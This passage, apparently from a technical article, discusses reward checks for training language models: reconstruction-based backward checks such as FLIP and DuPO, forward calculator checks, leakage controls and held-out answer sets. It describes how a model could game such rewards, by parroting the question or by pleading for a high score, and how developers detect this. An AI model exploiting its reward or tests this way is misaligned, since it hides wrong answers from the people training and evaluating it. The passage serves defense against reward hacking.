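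Screening the questions happens before the solver answers, so it can't catch a leak that the solver creates. For checks that read the whole response, a developer could adapt the control for leakage that Allamanis and colleagues used for code. The program would rebuild the question from only the sentences in the response that repeat it, score that reconstruction, and subtract the result from the score for the full response. In the cafeteria example, the wrong solution's score would drop from 1 to 0.

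Banning repetition outright would be a mistake because a clear solution has to mention the numbers it uses. The brief solution at the start scored badly because it left out the apples and the lunch.

### Adding a forward check

A calculator would catch "3 + 6 = 10" even if the solution repeats the question faithfully. Forward and backward checks have different weaknesses, so combining them is an obvious defense, but how a developer combines them matters.

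Wang and colleagues combined FLIP with three judging methods by majority vote, using the same small models for all four. Average accuracy fell from 34.5% for FLIP alone to 20.4% for the combination. Accuracy on staying on topic, where FLIP is strongest, fell from 59.6% to 32.5%. The judging methods were so unreliable that they mostly outvoted FLIP when it was right.

Requiring an output to pass both checks protects better than a vote. But if a model learns to pass the backward check every time, only the forward check can reject wrong answers. If it accepts 20% of them, the two checks together would also accept 20%. Training would then also favor outputs that fool the forward check, which might include pleas for a high score.

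A developer can watch for gaming by keeping a small set of problems with known answers out of the training data. If the reconstruction reward keeps rising while accuracy on those problems stalls or falls, the model has probably found a way to exploit the reward. She and colleagues found that DuPO and training on true answers led to similar test accuracy, which suggests that the model was solving the problems rather than exploiting the check.
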